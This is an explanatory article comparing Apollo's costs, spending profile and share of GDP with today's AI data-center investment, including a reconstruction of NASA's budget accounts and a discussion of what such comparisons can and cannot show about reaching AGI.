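# Apollo's cost and workforce compared with investment in AI

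## What was the Apollo program, and why is AI spending compared with it?

Apollo was the program in which NASA, the US civilian space agency, landed people on the moon. President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for it on May 25, 1961, and set the end of the decade as the deadline. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on July 20, 1969. Five more crews landed after them, the last in December 1972. Apollo has since become a common comparison for very large technical efforts, and in 2025 and 2026 executives, journalists and researchers have repeatedly compared it with investment in artificial intelligence.

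### Who paid for Apollo and who built it

Kennedy's motive was rivalry with the Soviet Union, which had put the first human into orbit on April 12, 1961. That same month he asked whether the United States had "a chance of beating the Soviets" to the moon and back. NASA could answer quickly because it had considered plans for a crewed landing as early as 1959 and begun concept studies in 1960, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, a budget history by a space advocacy group. The agency therefore had a rough idea of what it would need to build, although it had made only one human spaceflight, lasting fifteen minutes, when Kennedy spoke to Congress.

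American taxpayers funded Apollo through NASA's budget, which Congress approved one fiscal year at a time. In the 1960s, the government's fiscal year ran from July 1 to June 30, so the first moon landing came three weeks into fiscal 1970. Budget records give more than one figure for the same year because they include both obligations, the sums the government commits by contract, and outlays, the sums it actually pays, sometimes a year or more later. The Planetary Society uses obligations to put Apollo's cost at $25.8 billion for fiscal 1960 through 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars.

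NASA managed the work, and private contractors did most of the building. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each made one stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that sent the crews to the moon. North American also made the command and service module, which carried the astronauts to lunar orbit and home, and Grumman made the lunar module, which took two of them down to the surface. All of these companies were building for NASA, which had a single goal and stopped buying once it was met. In 1973, NASA told Congress that the program had met its objectives and needed no funding for fiscal 1974.

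### What AI investment buys

Most of the money going into AI comes from private companies. The press most often quotes their capital expenditure, or capex, which is what a company spends on assets it will use for years, such as land, buildings, power equipment and chips. Capex mostly excludes researchers' salaries and electricity bills. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) put that year's combined capex plans for four of them, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta, at more than $630 billion. Fortune also judged the spending unusually concentrated on a single purpose, adding computing power for AI.

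That computing power has many uses. A data center is a building full of networked computers, and an AI data center does two kinds of work. One is training, in which a model (such as the program behind a chatbot) learns from large amounts of data. Researchers measure it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The other is inference, which means running a finished model to answer its users. In September 2025, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a plan for at least 10 gigawatts of data centers. Salian's *NVIDIA, OpenAI Announce ‘the Biggest AI Infrastructure Deployment in History’* reported that the chips were intended for both training and inference. OpenAI had more than 700 million weekly users at the time, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the new capacity would "drive better models,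 drive revenue, drive everything." Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent computing power to outside customers, who may use it for fraud detection, drug design, or software unrelated to AI.

Some of the companies want more than good products. OpenAI's declared mission is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Its charter describes AGI as an autonomous system that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work (Goldman, 2025, *Meet the power broker of the AI age*). Fortune (2025) gave a looser definition, AI that equals humans at certain critical tasks, and pointed out that no definition is generally agreed. An AI could meet the looser definition years before it met OpenAI's.

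Stargate, a venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, is organized very differently from Apollo. It plans to invest $500 billion in data centers over four years, and its announcement names AGI as a goal. President Trump presented it at the White House, but the money was private, as Zvi Mowshowitz stressed at the time in *Stargate AI-1*, and the first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Mowshowitz also quotes the policy researcher Haydn Belfield, who objected to treating Stargate as the Apollo project of AI because it was not the only effort of its kind, since Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on data centers that year. Belfield thought railways, interstate highways and the phone network were closer parallels. In a later policy paper on American infrastructure, OpenAI (2025) similarly likened AI data centers to railroads,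 the electricity grid and fiber-optic cable, which investors paid for because customers wanted them.

### Who makes the comparison

The best-known recent version of the comparison comes from Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. At a conference in Berkeley on August 1, 2026, his interviewer asked whether spending on this scale could last. Sekhon called it "the biggest scientific bet our civilization has ever made" and said that it had "dwarfed the expenditures of the Apollo mission," as well as those of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. He added that only the railroads had cost more, and that they were not a scientific bet because people already knew how to build them and the only open question was whether they would make money. Lightsource (2026), a purchasing-software company, quoted him in a blog post by a founder who was in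 the audience. Roger, a Chinese-language newsletter writer, reports the same comparison in his own account of the talk in *Agentic AI Summit 2026*.

In dollar terms, Sekhon was right. Lightsource estimates the 2026 capital spending of five companies (the four above and Oracle) at $775–800 billion, more than twice the inflation-adjusted cost of the whole Apollo program. Sekhon called the spending a bet because AI revenue does not yet cover it. If it did, he said, the build-out would be "a commercial reality" and no longer a scientific wager. He also said the bet could go wrong in an "AI air pocket", in which the companies spend first, the revenue comes late, and the markets react.

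Brockman had made a similar remark on CNBC in the fall of 2025, saying that the infrastructure AGI requires "makes programs like the Apollo program almost small in comparison." By then OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to data centers, by Goldman's account, while its revenue was about $13 billion a year. Such commitments cover many years and may shrink, whereas the Apollo figure is money that NASA actually put under contract.

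Journalists also use the comparison, usually to help readers grasp very large numbers. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) compares nearly $1.6 trillion of AI investment since 2013, a figure it takes from Reuters, with the combined cost of Apollo, the Manhattan Project and the International Space Station. The AI total comes from investors around the world, while Apollo was one government's program.

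In July 2025, Arden Berg and Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI asked what the US government could buy if it spent on AI as heavily as it once spent on space (*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho, 2025). They measured spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. NASA's spending peaked at about 0.8% of GDP, which would have been about $244 billion a year in 2025. That share covers the whole agency, so Apollo's own was smaller. Berg and Ho supposed three years of spending at that rate, with four-fifths of the money going to hardware and each dollar buying 30% more computing power every year. If all those chips then worked on one model for 100 days, its training compute would come to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, several thousand times that of GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend. The estimate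 covers only the size of the training run, not whether the resulting model would be AGI.

### Illustrating size and inferring success

Sekhon, Brockman and TechRadar use Apollo to illustrate size. Others also infer from the size of the effort that it will succeed. When OpenAI announced Stargate, Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, wrote that the project was on the scale of Apollo and the Manhattan Project as a fraction of GDP, and that investment like this happens only when experts have vetted the science carefully and people believe it will work. A columnist in The Washington Times (June 2026) reasoned similarly about financial returns. The columnist wrote that AI spending dwarfs the Apollo program and the interstate highways, and predicted, "It will pay out," though perhaps not for all five of the big spenders.

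Anyone can use accounts to check a claim about the size of spending, such as Brown's. Stargate's $500 billion over four years is $125 billion a year. By Berg and Ho's figures, that is about 0.4% of American GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project at its peak and half of NASA's peak share. Brown's phrase "on the scale of" is therefore fair, provided that the partners raise and spend the money. The result of such a check depends on what each side of the comparison includes, which years it covers and how it adjusts for prices. It does not depend on whether AI ever reaches AGI, which the companies could fail to achieve even if they spent ten times as much as Apollo did.

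Inferring success from spending requires other evidence, and which evidence depends on how the money is supposed to matter. Brown argues that the money is a signal because investors have examined the science closely, so their willingness to invest is evidence that it will succeed. Testing that argument requires knowing what investors believe, how good their judgment has been in earlier booms, and whether they are betting on AGI at all. A hyperscaler that expects to rent out its chips for ordinary business software can justify a new data center without any view on AGI, and its capital spending is then little evidence of when AGI will come.

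Spending might also help cause AGI, because money buys chips, chips supply training compute, and more compute makes better models, until one is good enough to count as AGI. Berg and Ho worked through the early steps of this argument. The last step is the doubtful one, and it cannot be judged from Apollo's budget. The evidence has to come from how much AI's abilities have improved as compute has grown, and which abilities are still missing. The executives also turn to this kind of evidence when they talk about the future. Brockman told Goldman that "There's no bend in the scaling laws," the observed patterns by which models improve as developers add computing power and data. That is a reason to expect better models from bigger data centers, but it does not show how much better a model must get before it is AGI.

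Sekhon also forecast that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, is more likely than not to happen within two or three years. According to Roger, he based this on the speed of recent progress, not the size of the budget. Three years earlier, AI had been worse at mathematics than Sekhon's daughter in middle school, and now it was better than Sekhon. The Information reported that he called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis." On this account, the companies spend so much because they expect recursive self-improvement, so their spending is not separate evidence that it will happen.

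Apollo also had a target that everybody could recognize, which was to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them home by Kennedy's deadline. AGI has several competing definitions, and Brockman himself has described it as a "continuous process," so two people could agree on every fact about a future AI system and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. Anyone who uses Apollo to forecast when AGI will arrive has to specify which definition they are using.

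A further difficulty is that people cite Apollo because it succeeded. To know how often expensive efforts succeed, we would also need to look at those that failed. Money does seem to have helped Apollo. The Planetary Society argues that the program got the funds it needed when it needed them, and that most NASA programs since have not and have fallen behind schedule.

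## How much did Apollo cost, and what do the estimates include?

Published totals for the Apollo program range from $19.4 billion to $28 billion in the dollars of the time. Most of the difference comes from what each estimate includes, and some comes from mistakes. NASA's own cost estimators also had trouble agreeing. In *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, Casey Dreier (2019), who heads space policy at The Planetary Society, describes finding in NASA's archives an undated agenda for an "Apollo Cost Consensus Meeting." An anonymous note-taker had written on it that the data were "extremely sketchy" and that the figures typically differed by 15 to 20 percent. Dreier rebuilt the accounts year by year, which makes it possible to see what the competing totals contain.

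### What each total contains

Apollo's direct research and development costs were $20.6 billion, and another $5.2 billion for facilities, civil servants' salaries and the network that tracked the spacecraft brings the total to $25.8 billion. NASA had three main budget accounts in the 1960s. Research and Development paid for designing, building and flying the rockets and spacecraft, Construction of Facilities paid for buildings and launch pads, and Administrative Operations paid for the agency's staff and running costs. Nearly all the detailed records of Apollo's spending come from Research and Development, and counting only those direct costs gives the "$20 billion" that often appears online. Lafleur's *Costs of US piloted programs* gives $20.4 billion as the usual figure.

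The table builds up from the spacecraft to the whole agency, using The Planetary Society's figures for fiscal 1960 through 1973.

| Item | Billions of dollars | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spacecraft | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Launch vehicles | 9.4 | 17.5 |
| Development and operations | 3.1 | 20.6 (direct costs) |
| Facilities, salaries and overhead | 5.2 | 25.8 (Apollo program) |
| Project Gemini | 1.3 | 27.1 |
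| Robotic moon probes | 0.9 | 28.0 (lunar effort) |
| All other NASA work | 21.4 | 49.4 (all of NASA) |

Rockets were the largest item, at $9.4 billion. Of that, the Saturn V cost $6.6 billion, the smaller Saturn IB $1.1 billion, the early Saturn I $864 million, and separate engine development $880 million. The command and service module cost $3.8 billion and the lunar module $2.4 billion. The rest of the spacecraft spending, about $1.9 billion, went to guidance systems, testing and other support. How to divide costs among these categories is partly a matter of judgment. Dreier's spreadsheet, *Project Apollo 1960 - 1973*, lists $8.3 billion for spacecraft and $2.9 billion for development and operations, but its overall total is the same.

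The $5.2 billion for facilities and overhead helped build what are now the Johnson, Kennedy and Stennis space centers. At a House hearing in May 1963, a committee consultant said that $444 million had already gone to Launch Complex 39 in Florida, where the Saturn V took off, and its support facilities, according to Apollo Explorer's online copy of *Moonport*, NASA's history of the launch sites. The $25.8 billion is a better match for capital spending on AI data centers than the $20.6 billion, which leaves out Apollo's buildings. However, the $25.8 billion also includes civil servants' salaries.

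People can reasonably disagree about whether to raise the estimate from $25.8 billion to $28 billion. Dreier adds Gemini because its crews practiced rendezvous, the meeting of two craft in orbit, which Apollo needed. He adds the robotic probes because they mapped the moon's surface and tested conditions there before astronauts arrived. But NASA had started on the probes before anyone had approved a landing. Robert Seamans, the agency's general manager at the time, recalls in *Project Apollo* (Seamans, 2005) that Ranger, which photographed the moon before crashing into it, was already in development by January 1961. NASA chose a builder for Surveyor, the soft lander, on January 19, four months before Kennedy's speech to Congress. The agency would probably have spent part of the $907 million for the probes without any plan to send people. The case for including Gemini is stronger, since NASA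 began it later and Apollo depended on what its crews learned.

Estimates of Gemini's cost depend on which items are counted. American Spacecraft's *Manned Space Flight Schedule* puts it at $1.147 billion as of the end of 1966, counting only the items for which the Gemini program office was responsible.

NASA spent the remaining $21.4 billion on other projects, including weather and communications satellites and scientific probes. Counting the agency's whole budget as Apollo's therefore nearly doubles the estimate of the program's cost. Even the broad lunar effort took only about 57% of NASA's spending.

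### How Dreier rebuilt the accounts

Before Dreier's *A Higher-Fidelity Cost Analysis of Project Apollo* (2020), the most authoritative total was the $25.4 billion that NASA reported to Congress in written testimony in 1973. Moon Hoax Debunked's *The true cost of Apollo* (2017) traces that figure to page 1271 of the hearings on NASA's 1974 authorization. A House subcommittee held the hearings from February 27 to March 26, 1973, according to the catalog entry for the House Science and Astronautics Committee's *1974 NASA authorization* (1973). NASA rounded its figures and did not break them down by year. It also did not give separate costs for the command and service module, the lunar module or the Saturn V, which Dreier set out to provide.

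Dreier began with the budget requests that NASA sent to Congress for fiscal 1961 through 1974. Each request listed the agency's obligations, or the money it had actually committed, from two fiscal years earlier, so the request for fiscal 1965 contains the obligations for fiscal 1963. Obligations are a suitable measure of cost for a program like Apollo because 80 to 90 percent of NASA's budget in the 1960s went to outside contracts, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*.

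He then had to sort the figures into consistent categories, because NASA's accountants kept changing theirs. In the early 1960s they grouped the cost of developing the Saturn engines with the cost of buying them. Later they moved the purchases into the cost of each rocket and listed development separately. Without an adjustment, this change in bookkeeping would look like a jump in the price of a rocket.

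The yearly requests were much less useful for facilities and overhead, so Dreier relied on two internal reports that NASA's finance office had prepared for Congress, one covering fiscal 1961 to 1968 and the other fiscal 1969 to 1973. He took the costs of Gemini and the robotic probes from a data book NASA published in 1976.

When it was unclear whether to include an item, Dreier counted it if it contributed to the lunar effort or was likely to. For example, he included money that NASA spent on Saturn rockets before Apollo formally began, which is why his figure for launch vehicles is $9.4 billion and NASA's was $9.1 billion. He noted his choices in comments on individual spreadsheet cells, so anyone who disagrees can recalculate the totals. He later published the work in *Space Policy* as *An Improved Cost Analysis of the Apollo Program* (2022), with the yearly figures in The Planetary Society's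 *Project Apollo Program Obligations* (2022).

Dreier's total is within 1.6 percent of NASA's $25.4 billion, but the two figures are probably not independent. The later of the two internal reports is dated February 27, 1973, the day the House hearings opened, so NASA may well have used the same accounts for its testimony. Dreier's direct costs, which he assembled from fourteen separate budget requests, are a stricter check. His work is more valuable for its breakdown by year and component, which the 1973 testimony lacked and which any careful adjustment for inflation requires.

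### Why $19.4 billion is too low

The lowest total comes from a table on the NASA History Office's website called "Apollo Program Budget Appropriations." Richard Orloff compiled the table from a 1970s NASA chronology and printed it in *Apollo by the Numbers*, a statistical reference that NASA published in 2000. Dreier says of the table, "Don't use this as a source."

The table's title is wrong because none of its figures are appropriations, the money that Congress grants. The table lists the amounts NASA proposed to spend for fiscal 1962 and 1973, and obligations for the other years. Because it mixes the two, it apparently includes spending that never happened. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, a copy of NASA's history of the moon spacecraft, has an earlier version of the table that stops at June 1969. Of the $160 million it lists for fiscal 1962, $108 million is for orbital flight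 tests, biomedical tests and high-speed reentry tests. Dreier traced these items to a budget request from early 1961 and found no sign that NASA spent the money on them. He suspects that the agency folded the tests into Gemini.

The source chronology is also confusing on this point. The part that Apollo Explorer reproduces lists $617,164,000 as both NASA's fiscal 1963 request for Apollo and Congress's final appropriation, even though Congress appropriated $113 million less than NASA requested for the agency as a whole.

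Dreier points out that the table also shows no spending on the Saturn I before fiscal 1964, although the rocket first flew in 1961. The version in *Chariots for Apollo* lists $91 million for ten Saturn I rockets in fiscal 1963, under a separate heading, but nothing for the three years before that.

The column for NASA's total budget gives a sum of $56 billion, but Dreier found that its entries add up to $41 billion. Neither number matches the true total of $49.4 billion, because the column leaves out the accounts for construction and administration. The *Chariots for Apollo* version also contains an addition error, with the Apollo items for fiscal 1964 adding up to $14 million less than the total printed above them.

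The missing indirect costs affect the total more than any of these errors. The table's total is $6.4 billion below Dreier's figure for the program. The gap consists of $5.2 billion in facilities, salaries and overhead, and $1.2 billion in direct spending. The two sources give similar figures for the major hardware, at $6.4 billion against $6.6 billion for the Saturn V and $2.2 billion against $2.4 billion for the lunar module.

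The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, nevertheless relied on the table in 2009. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives Apollo's cost as $19.4 billion "according to NASA," and its source note cites *Apollo by the Numbers*. The service used that figure to calculate how much Congress would have to spend on energy research each year to match Apollo's average annual spending. Using $25.8 billion would have raised the target by about a third. NASA's $25.4 billion figure had been in the congressional record since 1973.

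### How good were the early forecasts?

Between December 1960 and February 1961, officials heard estimates for a moon landing as low as $7 billion and as high as $38 billion. The high estimates came first, at a cabinet meeting on December 20, 1960, where President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, reported a range of $26 billion to $38 billion. Apollo eventually cost just under $26 billion. The low end of his range was probably this close partly by luck, since NASA had not yet decided how to get to the moon or how large a rocket it would need.

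Seven weeks later, a NASA group under George Low, the head of its human spaceflight program, estimated $7 billion: $3 billion for the spacecraft and $4 billion for the launch vehicles. NASA eventually spent $17.5 billion on those two items, two and a half times as much. Seamans adds that the group left out Gemini and allowed far too little for facilities and operations. The group had only a month, however, and according to its instructions, specific costs were "not possible at this time."

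James Webb became NASA's administrator that February and had to give Congress a cost estimate. The best-known account of how he arrived at it comes from Piers Bizony's biography of him, which *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program* summarizes. NASA's staff first projected $10 billion. Webb objected that this assumed everything would work every time, and they raised the estimate to $13 billion. He then told Congress that Apollo would cost more than $20 billion, and when colleagues asked where the number had come from, he said that he had "put an administrator's discount on it."

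Webb's estimate of "upwards of" $20 billion held up well, although how well depends on the end date. NASA's final figure of $25.4 billion was 27 percent above $20 billion, but it covered six landings and the years through 1973. By the year of the first landing, the agency had spent about $21.4 billion on its lunar landing program, according to Statista's *Amount spent on NASA's Manned Lunar Landing Program, from 1961 to 1969*. That was only 7 percent over, and part of the excess was inflation. Webb's "upwards of" also allowed for a higher total. His staff's revised estimate was much less accurate, at about half the final cost. Webb got close by adding more than 50 percent to it on his own judgment.

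Later estimates changed much less. In 1966 NASA told a Senate committee that Apollo would cost $22.718 billion, assuming the landing required all 12 improved Saturn I rockets and all 15 Saturn Vs on order. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, and NASA redesigned much of the spacecraft. By May its estimate was $23.190 billion, according to the committee report in NASA's *Effects of the Apollo 204 Accident on Schedule and Cost of the Apollo Program* (1968). The increase of $472 million, about 2 percent, came mostly from stretching out the launch schedule. The final cost was $2.2 billion higher than the May estimate.

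### What the totals still leave out

Even the $28 billion excludes Project Mercury, which put the first Americans in space. Lafleur puts Mercury's cost at $277 million in 1965 dollars, so including it would raise the cost of the lunar effort by only about 1 percent. Low's group expected most of the onboard systems needed for later flights to come from Mercury or be developed from Mercury's systems.

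The cost of other agencies' help is harder to estimate. NASA agreed to pay for maintenance and operations on Merritt Island, the site of its new launch complex, while the Air Force paid for them at Cape Canaveral. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, NASA's launch office also budgeted for roads, power, water and tracking instruments that were in effect Air Force requirements. The Navy sent ships to pick up returning crews, including the carrier *Hornet* for Apollo 11. NASA's accounts include such help only where NASA paid for it.

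NASA used some Apollo hardware for later missions. The last Saturn V launched the Skylab space station in 1973, and the last Apollo spacecraft flew in 1975 to meet a Soviet crew in orbit. NASA had told the Senate committee that if the landing came early, it could reduce Apollo's cost by charging unused rockets and spacecraft to a follow-on program. Apollo's cost therefore depends slightly on how NASA divided the cost of leftover hardware between programs.

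The largest omission is probably the rocket work that came before NASA. Dreier's count begins with fiscal 1960, so it includes early spending on the Saturn but not what the armed services had spent building up the people and knowledge behind it. Wernher von Braun's team had developed the V-2 missile in wartime Germany and then built missiles for the US Army before moving to NASA. The agency also absorbed the Navy's Vanguard satellite team, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the laboratories of its predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. By the time Eisenhower left office in January 1961, NASA had authorized development of the F-1 and J-2 engines, which later powered the Saturn V. Low's group could therefore report the next month that a safe trip to the moon would require no inventions or breakthroughs.

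## How large was Apollo at its peak, and why did spending peak three years before the landing?

In fiscal 1966, Apollo accounted for about 2.5% of US federal spending and 0.44% of GDP. NASA as a whole accounted for 4.4% and 0.8%. People often cite NASA's figures as Apollo's, including in discussions of AI, which makes the program look almost 80% bigger than it was.

### Spending by year

The table compares Apollo's obligations with NASA's outlays. The obligations are Dreier's figures, which The Planetary Society breaks down by fiscal year. The outlays come from *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2010, Historical Tables*, published by the Office of Management and Budget. That series starts in 1962, so the two NASA entries with an asterisk are budget totals from *Appendix H*, the funding table in the NASA history *Chariots for Apollo*. The GDP figures for the percentages come from *The Budget for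 Fiscal Year 2009, Historical Tables*. Amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Apollo ($bn) | NASA ($bn) | Apollo, % of federal outlays | NASA, % of federal outlays | Apollo, % of GDP | NASA, % of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 0.06 | 0.52* | – | – | 0.01 | – |
| 1961 | 0.30 | 0.96* | – | – | 0.06 | – |
| 1962 | 0.88 | 1.26 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 1963 | 2.00 | 2.55 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
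| 1964 | 3.17 | 4.17 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 1965 | 3.20 | 5.09 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 1966 | 3.33 | 5.93 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| 1967 | 3.38 | 5.43 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| 1968 | 3.01 | 4.72 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 1969 | 2.45 | 4.25 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 1970 | 1.93 | 3.75 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 1971 | 1.11 | 3.38 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 1972 | 0.78 | 3.42 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
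| 1973 | 0.18 | 3.31 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Apollo's annual budget grew more than tenfold between 1961 and 1964, then stayed between $3.17 billion and $3.38 billion through 1967. The four years from 1964 through 1967 account for half of the program's cost. By June 30, 1969, three weeks before the first landing, NASA had committed $21.8 billion, or 84% of what it would spend on Apollo in total.

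Apollo's spending was nearly flat around its peak, so the peak year depends on the measure. Adjusted for inflation, spending peaked in 1966, according to the Planetary Society. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts the annual maximum at roughly $42 billion in 2025 dollars. Without the inflation adjustment, spending was $41 million higher in 1967 than in 1966. As a share of federal outlays, Apollo peaked in 1965, just ahead of 1964. As a share of GDP it peaked in 1964, because the economy was growing by 7 to 10 percent a year before inflation adjustment while Apollo's budget barely changed. The peak year therefore ended two to five years before the landing, depending on the measure, and the familiar figure of three years is based on inflation-adjusted spending.

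### NASA's share and Apollo's share

Federal outlays in fiscal 1966 were $134.532 billion and GDP was $752.9 billion. Dividing three different spending figures by these totals gives the shares that people quote, and another that would probably be better to use.

| Fiscal 1966 | $ million | Share of federal outlays | Share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of NASA | 5,933 | 4.4% | 0.79% |
| Apollo, older NASA table | 2,967 | 2.2% | 0.39% |
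| Apollo, Dreier's costs | 3,334 | 2.5% | 0.44% |

The top row agrees with the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*, which lists NASA at 4.4% of outlays that year. The middle row reproduces the shares that the Congressional Research Service published in 2009, 2.2% and 0.4%. That row's spending figure comes from the NASA table that Dreier warns against, but for this one year the table's $2.97 billion is close to Dreier's $2.94 billion for direct costs. The $393 million that Dreier adds for buildings, staff and tracking accounts for almost all of the difference between the two Apollo rows.

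The Congressional Research Service also gives NASA's total funding in 1966 as $4.5 billion, which would make Apollo two-thirds of the agency's funding, but that total leaves out construction and administration. Dreier's figure for Apollo is 56% of the $5.9 billion that NASA paid out.

Apollo's percentages of federal outlays are also approximate because they divide obligations (money committed) by outlays (money paid), which came later. In 1963, for instance, Apollo's obligations were 78% of NASA's total outlays, a figure that reflects unpaid bills more than Apollo's share of the agency's work. Apollo's payments probably peaked somewhat later than 1965.

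The AI comparisons change a good deal depending on whether one uses NASA's peak share of GDP or Apollo's. Berg and Ho's hypothetical government AI budget of $244 billion a year is based on NASA's. At Apollo's peak share, between 0.44% and 0.50%, the budget would be about $135 billion to $150 billion. As a share of GDP, Stargate's planned yearly spending is half of NASA's peak but close to Apollo's, so Noam Brown's comparison of Stargate with Apollo is more accurate than it looks when measured against NASA's peak.

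### Why the money came before the flights

Most of Apollo's cost was in preparing to fly. Before a crew could fly, NASA had to build launch sites and test stands, design and test the rockets and spacecraft, and pay contractors to manufacture them. By the time the first crewed mission, Apollo 7, flew in October 1968, annual spending was well below its peak.

The yearly breakdown that The Planetary Society published shows the categories peaking one after another:

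- Construction peaked in 1964 at $638 million and had fallen to $29 million by 1966. NASA had committed 83% of all its construction money for Apollo by the middle of 1964.
- Launch vehicles peaked in 1966 at $1.54 billion. By 1969, the year before the landing in budget terms, they were down to $578 million.
- Spacecraft peaked in 1967 at $1.28 billion.
- Development, support and operations, the category that includes running the missions, peaked in 1968 at $546 million.

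Operations rose from 6% of Apollo's budget in 1966 to 40% in 1972, but only because spending on everything else had shrunk. Even at their peak, operations cost about a third as much as the rockets had at theirs. The four categories peaked at different times, which also helps explain the plateau, since spacecraft spending was still rising as construction spending fell.

In 2019 dollars, NASA's spending on the lunar module rose from $1.6 billion in its first full fiscal year of development to $5.4 billion three years later.

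Congress could still have avoided an early peak by spreading the same money evenly and accepting a later landing. Dreier contrasts Apollo with Artemis, NASA's current program to return astronauts to the moon. Artemis has averaged about $6 billion a year since 2017, and for most of its existence it has received about the same amount each year regardless of the problems it faced. Under a 1962 plan for Apollo, spending would have peaked even sooner, in 1964. Spending fell for political as well as technical reasons, so its rise and fall partly reflect how much Congress was willing to fund.

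### The Norden-Rayleigh curve

Cost analysts' standard description of this rise and fall is the Rayleigh model. Peter Norden developed it at IBM between 1956 and 1964 while studying how to estimate and manage hardware projects, according to the software-research blog Shape of Code. *Using the Rayleigh Model to Assess Future Acquisition Contract Performance* (Davis, Christle and Abba, 2009) explains the reasoning. At the start of a difficult project, most of the problems are still undefined, so only a few people can work usefully. As the problems become clearer, managers can divide them into tasks for many people to work on in parallel. Later the tasks run out, and the project needs fewer people.

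The formula for cumulative cost is

c(t) = d(1 − e^(−αt²))

where t is the time in years since work began, d is the total that the cost approaches, and α sets how quickly it gets there. The rate of spending is the derivative, 2αdt·e^(−αt²). It starts at zero, rises to a maximum at t = 1/√(2α), and then tails off more slowly than it rose. At the maximum, the project has used 39% of its money, whatever the values of d and α.

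The cost never quite reaches d, so analysts have to decide when to count the project as finished. If they choose the point when 3% of the cost remains, the formula reproduces a common rule of thumb that a project has spent 60% of its money by the halfway point. Spending then peaks 38% of the way through. Davis and colleagues prefer a 1% cutoff because many defense contracts continue well past the 3% point.

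Apollo's figures fit the curve closely if time is measured from July 1, 1961, the start of the first fiscal year after Kennedy's speech. With d set to $25.8 billion and α to 0.028, the curve stays within three percentage points of Dreier's cumulative total at the end of every fiscal year. On the curve, spending peaks in the fall of 1965, early in fiscal 1966.

| End of fiscal year | Share of Apollo's cost committed | Norden-Rayleigh curve |
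| --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | 5% | 3% |
| 1964 | 25% | 22% |
| 1966 | 50% | 50% |
| 1968 | 75% | 75% |
| 1970 | 92% | 90% |
| 1972 | 99% | 97% |

The curve fits individual years less closely than cumulative totals, though, because errors in different years cancel out in the totals. It has a rounded peak, whereas Apollo's spending plateaued, so it predicts $3.57 billion for 1965 and $3.67 billion for 1966, 10% to 12% more than NASA committed. Its prediction for 1970 is 16% too low.

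The result also depends on the starting date. Dreier's figures begin in July 1959, with early work on the Saturn rocket. A curve that starts there and matches the true total for 1966 is off by almost ten points in 1970. July 1961 is a reasonable starting date because the large sums began then, but it is chosen after seeing the data.

NASA's Johnson Space Center devised the "beta curve" in the 1960s to spread a project's cost over a fixed period (Bitten, Emmons and Freaner, 2008, *In Search of the Optimal Funding Profile*). The planner chooses how much of the money to spend by the halfway point, and the center typically used 50% or 60%. Apollo had spent 50% of its money by the halfway point if one counts from July 1959 to June 1973, and 63% if one counts from July 1961.

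Later NASA missions varied in when they planned to spend their money. Bitten and colleagues examined the initial budgets of 40 robotic science missions and found that 17 planned to spend about half the money by the halfway point, 14 planned to spend more of it early, and 9 planned to spend more of it late. NASA often based this timing on what it could afford that year, with little regard for what the mission needed. On average, missions with evenly split budgets had the smallest overruns and delays. The initial budget for the Phoenix Mars lander put most of the spending late because NASA expected to reuse hardware from a canceled mission. NASA had overestimated how much it could reuse, so the project needed more money early on.

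Apollo followed the curve well, but the curve describes a common pattern and is not a law. It relates the peak to the end of the work, and Apollo's work continued after the first landing in July 1969, a date the formula does not predict. With the values above and the 3% rule, the curve puts the finish in September 1972, three months before the last crew landed.

### Does AI spending follow such a curve?

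Spending on a single data center probably peaks before the center is running, much as Apollo's spending peaked before the landing. The owner spends little during planning, a great deal while building the halls and filling them with chips, and less once they are running. Spending across the industry can follow a different pattern because it is the sum of many projects with different starting dates. If companies start a batch of projects every year, and each batch costs 50% more than the last, spending on each project rises and falls while total spending grows by 50% a year. The total falls only when companies start fewer or smaller projects.

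Total AI investment was still rising in late 2026, and it has no obvious final total, which is what d represents in the Norden-Rayleigh model. The model assumes that a project has a limited number of problems and that spending falls because people have solved most of them. NASA could stop buying Saturn Vs once it had enough for the planned flights, but an AI company that has trained one model normally starts on a larger one.

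The data centers also serve paying customers. NASA had no use for a sixteenth Saturn V unless it added a mission, but a cloud company that finds more customers has a reason to buy more chips. If a laboratory built AGI by OpenAI's definition, demand for computing power would probably rise because so many customers would want to use the system. AI spending might then peak after AGI is built, whereas Apollo's spending peaked three years before the landing.

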